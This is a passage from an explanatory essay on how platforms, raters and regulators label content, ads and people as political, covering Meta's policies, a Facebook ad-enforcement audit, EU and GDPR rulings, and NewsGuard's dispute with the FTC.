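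The Defense Department took a different approach. In a memo of 20 October, it called compliance with the principles mandatory and supplied contract templates, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Its buyers can adapt the wording to the context and risk of each purchase, so two offices could ask the same vendor for different evidence of neutrality. In 2025, an office that relied on Anthropic's paired prompts would have ranked xAI's Grok 4 near the top, while one that relied on users' ratings would have ranked xAI's models near the bottom.

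## Using political labels on platforms and contesting them

A political label has little effect until somebody acts on it. Platforms use labels to decide how many people see a post and whether an advertisement can run, and advertising agencies use them to decide which websites get advertising money. The people affected rarely chose the definition or the annotators, and many don't know that the label exists.

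A food bank in Lyon might write two Facebook posts. One asks for donations to feed 200 families over the winter. The other makes the same request and adds that cuts to housing benefit have doubled the queue. Hardly anyone would call the first post political, but reasonable annotators could disagree about the second. If the platform's classifier labels the second post political, the food bank may lose readers or donations.

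### Which posts count as political

In February 2021, a month after the attack on the US Capitol, Facebook announced that it would test showing people less political content. It estimated that politics made up about 6% of what users saw. The company, now called Meta, extended the reduction worldwide in 2022. In February 2024, its Instagram and Threads apps stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user didn't follow, unless the user changed a setting.

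Meta told users that political content was potentially related to "laws, elections, or social topics". The first two are fairly clear, but "social topics" could cover both of the food bank's posts, since poverty is a social topic whether or not anyone mentions benefit cuts. It could also cover a photograph of two men's wedding. The definition names no party and so appears neutral, but in practice it probably catches more of the everyday posts of people whose rights are in dispute.

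The reduction seems to have had effects Meta didn't intend. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that outlets Facebook considered high quality, such as Fox News and CNN, had lost more views than outlets users trusted less. Donations through Facebook's fundraising tool had also fallen. The classifier may not have caused the drop in donations, since other things changed in the same period. Still, a charity that depends on strangers seeing its appeals has good reason to worry about being labelled political.

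Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the policy "pretty blunt" in January 2025 and announced that Meta would reverse it. Meta would rank political posts from followed accounts much like other posts, and would let users choose how much political content it recommended. That choice still depends on a classifier, so users who ask for less political content get less of what Meta defines as political.

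### Political advertisements

Platforms have more reason to be strict with advertisements, since a campaign can pay to reach people who would never follow it. Facebook's system relied largely on advertisers' honesty. They had to declare political ads, prove who they were and attach a "Paid for by" notice. Facebook then looked for political ads that hadn't been declared.

*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) examined 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers, mostly from the second half of 2020, and counted 4.2 million as political. Advertisers had declared the great majority of these themselves. For every 100 undeclared ads that Facebook flagged as political, it missed 161 others that were political. In the United States, 55% of the ads it flagged weren't political. Overall, Facebook was wrong about 83% of the undeclared ads that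 either it or the researchers considered political.

Facebook's errors also varied by country. Among pages that clearly belonged to political advertisers, the share of ads Facebook missed was up to 53 times as high in some countries as in the United States.

Detectors have improved since 2020, but the share of wrongful flags is high partly because political ads are rare among undeclared ads. If 1,000 of 100,000 undeclared ads are political, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the others will flag 900 political ads and 990 ordinary ones, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. Any detector of something rare has this problem unless its false positive rate is extremely low.

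A wrongful flag used to be only a nuisance for the food bank, which could verify its identity, add the notice and run the ad anyway. That changed in the European Union in October 2025, when its regulation on political advertising began to apply. The regulation requires political ads to carry a label and disclose who paid for them and how much. It also restricts targeting and allows fines of up to 6% of a company's annual turnover. Google had already announced that it would stop taking political ads in the EU, and Meta followed, calling the requirements unworkable. A flagged advertiser on these platforms in the EU now has to persuade them that its ad isn't political, because declaring it as political no longer allows it to run.

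The EU and Meta define political advertising differently. The EU regulation covers messages from political actors, except purely private or commercial ones, and messages "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or lawmaking. Meta's ban covers political, electoral and "social issue" advertising, and its social issues have long included the economy, health, immigration and civil rights. If the purpose of the food bank's second post is to raise money, it could arguably fall outside the law's definition but inside Meta's. Much of the burden on charities may therefore come from the platform's category rather than the law, although lawmakers gave platforms a strong reason to be cautious.

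The 2022 error rates can't be applied to the ban, and error rates under the ban could be higher. Honest advertisers used to do most of the sorting by declaring their own political ads. Now a declared ad won't run, so advertisers in borderline cases have good reason not to declare, which leaves much more of the sorting to the classifier.

A complete ban on political ads means nobody has to decide whether an ad is left or right, but it affects parties unequally. An established party with a million followers can still reach them with ordinary posts, while a new party that relied on paid ads can't.

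### Labels on people

Platforms have also labelled their users. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, Pew Research Center (2019) asked 963 American adults on Facebook to open the page listing the interests and traits the company had assigned to them for advertising. Facebook had given 51% of them a political label, such as liberal, moderate or conservative. Of those, 73% said the label described them very or somewhat accurately, and 27%, or about 14% of all the users surveyed, said it didn't. Before the survey, 74% of the users hadn't known the list existed.

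A person's own account of their politics is much better ground truth than anything available for a news article. Even so, the 73% may be too high. People saw Facebook's answer before judging it, which may have swayed them, as GPT-4o's labels swayed crowd workers. A moderate labelled a liberal might also say that the label described them "somewhat accurately". In January 2022, Meta removed ad-targeting options that referred to political beliefs, but a ranking system can still learn people's politics from what they click on.

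European law treats such labels as especially sensitive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to process data that reveals political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to information that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, so a company can't escape the rule because its classifier is often wrong.

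In the best-known case of political labelling, Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, used an algorithm from 2017 to estimate which parties people were likely to favour, based on social and demographic characteristics. It sold data to organisations for targeted advertising. One man discovered that the algorithm had assigned him a high affinity with a particular party. The company hadn't shared this label with anyone, but he found it insulting, said it had upset him and made him feel exposed, and sued for €1,000.

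The company argued that the affinities were only statistical estimates about groups. Austria's Supreme Court disagreed, because the company had attached the estimate to a named person. In May 2023, the EU court ruled that people are entitled to compensation for a GDPR violation only if it caused them damage, though the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

This outcome seems reasonable for the individual, but it doesn't offer much help in correcting a label. Suppose 60% of people with the man's age, address and education vote for the party. The estimate is then statistically accurate but may still be wrong about him. More data might improve it, but he wanted the company to stop making any estimate, which is usually the right remedy for labels on people.

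The law also makes auditing harder. To find out whether a platform wrongly removes more posts from one side, a researcher needs to know which side the authors are on, and inferring this from their posts produces the kind of data that the GDPR protects. The regulation has an exception for research with suitable safeguards, but an auditor in Europe would still do better to label texts rather than authors when the question allows it.

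### Rating news sites for advertisers and AI companies

Advertisers mostly don't choose the websites where their ads appear. According to NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), the average automated campaign runs on 44,000 sites. NewsGuard, an American company founded in 2018, sells ratings that help advertisers avoid sites they wouldn't want to pay for. It says that Geico, an insurer owned by Warren Buffett's company, was unintentionally the largest advertiser one year on Sputnik News, a Russian state outlet.

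NewsGuard rates reliability, unlike AllSides, which rates political leaning. Its analysts check nine criteria, and a site receives either all the points for a criterion or none:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
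| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

None of the criteria mentions politics. The last four, worth 25 points, are close to matters of fact, since anyone can look for an owner's name on a website. The others need judgement, which could be politically biased. An analyst has to decide which claims to check, how many false stories count as "repeatedly" and whether a mistake is "egregious". Each criterion is scored all-or-nothing, so a site that narrowly fails the first two and meets all the others drops from 100 to 60.

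Conservatives have long argued that NewsGuard's ratings favour the left. In *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, Vazquez (2023) reports that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. Vazquez wrote the analysis for the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press. The group used AllSides' ratings to classify outlets as left or right, so its result depends on AllSides' labels as well as NewsGuard's.

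NewsGuard replies that it rates some conservative outlets above liberal ones. Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the Washington Examiner higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than the Daily Kos. It adds that the left complains too. Consortium News, a left-wing site, sued NewsGuard for defamation, and a federal court dismissed the case.

Both sets of figures can be correct. Suppose ten left-leaning outlets all score 90, while of ten right-leaning outlets, seven score 90 and three score 10. The right-leaning average is 66, a gap of 24 points, although most outlets on the right do as well as those on the left. NewsGuard could cite many pairs in which a conservative outlet scores at least as high as a liberal one, and its critics could cite the gap in averages. The average also depends heavily on how many small, unreliable sites the list includes from each side.

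Neither argument settles whether the ratings are fair. As with account suspensions, a gap would prove bias only if both sides met the criteria equally often, and NewsGuard chose its three pairs itself. A better test would have left- and right-leaning analysts score the same random sample of sites, one criterion at a time, with the sites' names removed from the articles. If they agreed about headlines and ownership but disagreed about false content, the test would at least show which criterion was in dispute.

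The ratings now also affect chatbots. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reports that NewsGuard began offering its data to AI companies in February 2023. NewsGuard suggested that developers use the ratings in training so that models could recognise trustworthy sources. Sibarium objects mainly that NewsGuard rates China Daily, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese government, more than twice as high as Newsmax, a conservative American channel.

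A state newspaper can earn points for naming its owner, labelling its advertising and avoiding misleading headlines, none of which would make it a good source on Xinjiang. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument against using the total score than against the individual judgements behind it. A developer who removes every site below 60 from a model's training data treats a missing biography and a false story as the same kind of fault, differing only in size. Using the nine answers separately would avoid that and let the developer add a rule about state control.

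### The FTC's investigation and the merger order

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sent NewsGuard a demand for information, much like a subpoena. It contained 31 requests covering NewsGuard's ratings, methods, finances, customers and correspondence since 2018.

Before he became chairman of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" in a November 2024 statement. The next month he wrote that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), Ferguson sets out the theory behind the investigation. Under that theory, an advertising agency may decide on its own to avoid a website, but competing agencies that agree to use the same lists of unsuitable sites may be taking part in an illegal boycott.

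There is a sensible idea in this, whatever Ferguson's motives. A site that one rater has misjudged can still sell ad space through other agencies if each agency chooses its own list, but if they all follow one standard, a single wrong label can cut the site off from most large advertisers. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three of the biggest agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of following a common standard since 2018. The complaint alleged that they worked through trade associations with their rivals Omnicom and IPG to set a shared "Brand Safety Floor" that excluded "misinformation". The three companies settled, so no court has tested the evidence at trial.

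The FTC had already used a merger to change how advertising agencies treat ratings. It allowed Omnicom to buy IPG on conditions set out in a consent order. The first version of the order, from June 2025, barred Omnicom from agreements with others that hindered advertising on the basis of "political or ideological viewpoints", according to the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). Newsmax and other conservative organisations objected that this might not be enough, and Newsmax complained specifically that the order didn't cover NewsGuard.

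The final version, the FTC's *Decision and Order* of September 2025, defines political or ideological viewpoints much more broadly, to include viewpoints on "the veracity of news reporting", such as calling something misinformation or biased. The order also covers journalistic standards set by third parties and commitments to diversity, equity and inclusion. Omnicom's media-buying businesses may not rely on lists or ratings that distinguish publishers on any of these grounds, even if no competitor is involved. The order runs for ten years.

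This definition treats a finding that a site repeatedly publishes false stories as a political viewpoint, like a finding that the site is conservative. Some accusations of misinformation are political, and a regulator might reasonably want agencies to keep them separate from checks for fake clicks or malware, but others concern factual errors, such as the wrong date for an election. The order exempts "fraudulent content" without defining it, so Omnicom has to decide which falsehoods count as fraud, and the FTC can disagree.

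The order expressly permits lists that Omnicom develops at a particular client's direction, so an insurer that asks for NewsGuard's ratings may still get them. NewsGuard therefore overstates the restriction a little when it says that the order effectively prohibits Omnicom from using its services. But Omnicom can't apply the ratings by default or offer one client's list to another. A small company that sells to agencies may lose most of its business without that default, since few advertisers have time to form an opinion about 44,000 websites.

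The FTC told a court that the April settlements impose materially identical conditions, and it later obtained a similar order against Havas, the last of the six largest agencies. A rule that began as a condition of one merger now covers all six. The government had objected to the agencies adopting one standard for the whole industry, but its orders also impose a common standard on them, though a different one.

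### NewsGuard's lawsuit

NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026. It argues that the investigation and the merger condition violate the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions, and that the demand for documents was an unreasonable search. To win its retaliation claim, NewsGuard has to show that the Constitution protects its ratings, that the FTC's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the FTC acted because of the ratings.

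NewsGuard notes that even biased ratings would be protected speech. Although much of the dispute is about bias, a court could uphold NewsGuard's right to publish its ratings, or rule for the FTC, without deciding whether the ratings are fair.

The sides disagree on the other two requirements. NewsGuard relies on Ferguson's statements, the change to the merger order after Newsmax complained, and a similar case involving Media Matters, a left-wing group that monitors conservative media. Media Matters had persuaded a judge to block an FTC demand from the same investigation, and the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, left that injunction in place.

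Ferguson replies that NewsGuard was one of seventeen organisations with outstanding demands, that many of the others don't rate news, and that every investigation requires its targets to spend time and money. Staff had also narrowed several requests. He adds that NewsGuard hadn't claimed to have changed anything it published. At a hearing in early 2026, however, NewsGuard's lawyer said it had stopped publishing reports on domestic misinformation and now covered only foreign misinformation, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*.

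The number of demands is decent evidence that the FTC was interested in more than NewsGuard. It is weaker evidence about motive, since a regulator can investigate a group of organisations because it dislikes what they say. The wording of the merger order seems harder for the FTC to explain. The FTC said it was worried about collusion between agencies, but the revision described the kind of judgement that NewsGuard sells, and one of the companies that asked for the revision was a site NewsGuard had rated poorly.

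NewsGuard's account of the harm has been less consistent. In its January petition, the company said its legal costs were more than 28% of its revenue from services to advertisers. In court, its lawyer said they were over 30% of total revenue, which would be a much heavier burden if the company has other large sources of income.

In April the FTC withdrew its demand for documents, saying the settlements with the agencies had made it unnecessary. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it hadn't shown irreparable harm. She allowed NewsGuard to ask again, but it appealed at once.

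The D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on 6 October 2026. NewsGuard's lawyer, Robert Corn-Revere, argued that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", as quoted in MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The judges pressed him on what harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. A victory at this stage would protect NewsGuard only while the case continued, and the orders against the other agencies come from a different court, in Texas.

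### What each remedy can fix

The food bank, the Austrian and Newsmax all want to challenge a label, but they don't need the same remedy.

Publishing a label's definition helps people understand why they got it. If Meta published its full instructions for "social topics", with examples, the food bank could see whether mentioning benefit cuts was the problem and rewrite its post. Disclosure also lets critics dispute particular findings, as Newsmax can with NewsGuard, which explains how it applied each criterion and includes the publisher's comments. But NewsGuard discloses far more than most platforms do and is still accused of bias. Disclosure also doesn't prevent careless enforcement. Facebook's rules on political ads were public in 2020, and it still made the mistakes that Le Pochat and colleagues found.

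A company can also publish its annotators' politics to show whether one group supplied most of the labels. It should give totals for each group, since naming a team's only conservative invites harassment. In Europe it would need the annotators' explicit consent or another exception, because the law protects their political opinions as it does everyone else's. But the totals alone can't show whether annotators' politics affected the labels, and a politically balanced team can still work from a poor definition.

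Comparing error rates for each side is the best way to find a pattern that no single complaint would reveal. In January 2025, Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten recent removals may have been mistakes, but he didn't say whose posts they were. Outsiders can seldom work out how a platform's mistakes divide between the sides, because they don't see the ads it rejects before publication. A regulator could require platforms to give independent auditors a random sample of both accepted and rejected ads, though the results would still depend on whose labels counted as correct.

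Appeals can correct individual mistakes, which statistics can't. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content, let users complain, and involve qualified staff in deciding complaints. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body. An appeal is probably the food bank's best option, provided that the reviewer uses a narrower definition of "political" than the classifier's. If the definitions are the same, the appeal won't change the result. Appeals also take time, and a campaign gains almost nothing from winning one after the election.

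Appeals can make errors less equal. Suppose a platform's classifier wrongly blocks 50 ads from each of two parties. The first party has lawyers and appeals 80% of its blocked ads, the second appeals 20%, and 90% of appeals succeed. The first party ends up with 14 wrongly blocked ads and the second with 41. Platforms can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of decisions themselves and by correcting every similar ad when one appeal succeeds. Appeals also miss the opposite error, because advertisers don't complain when their own political ads go undetected.

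The last approach is to let people choose who does the labelling. Bluesky, a social network, has allowed this since 2024. Anyone can set up a labelling service, and users can subscribe to the ones they trust and decide whether each kind of label should hide a post, add a warning or have no effect. Users therefore don't have to agree on a single definition of political content. One person might subscribe to a service that marks American politics broadly, and another to one that marks only posts about candidates.

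Letting users choose which labeling services to subscribe to works best for labels that only affect what the subscriber sees. It would have suited Meta's reduction of political content, because people who want less politics in their feeds mean different things by "politics." Even there, most people never change their settings, so the default matters more than the number of alternatives. Bluesky also keeps its own moderation service switched on in its official app, and users can't restore removed content by subscribing to a different service.

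Letting readers choose who labels content doesn't protect the people being labeled. A writer can't stop others from subscribing to a service that marks her as an extremist, and if half of her readers subscribe, she loses them without any decision by the platform. Readers also can't choose who labels ads under a ban on political advertising, because the platform has to run each ad or reject it.

The FTC's orders apply a version of the same idea to advertisers. They let each client choose its own list but bar the agency from choosing one for everyone. An agency may use ratings such as NewsGuard's only after a client has asked for them, and an advertiser that has never heard of NewsGuard is unlikely to ask. The orders would be a fair compromise if clients could easily compare raters from the left, the right and elsewhere, and if agencies could present the options openly.
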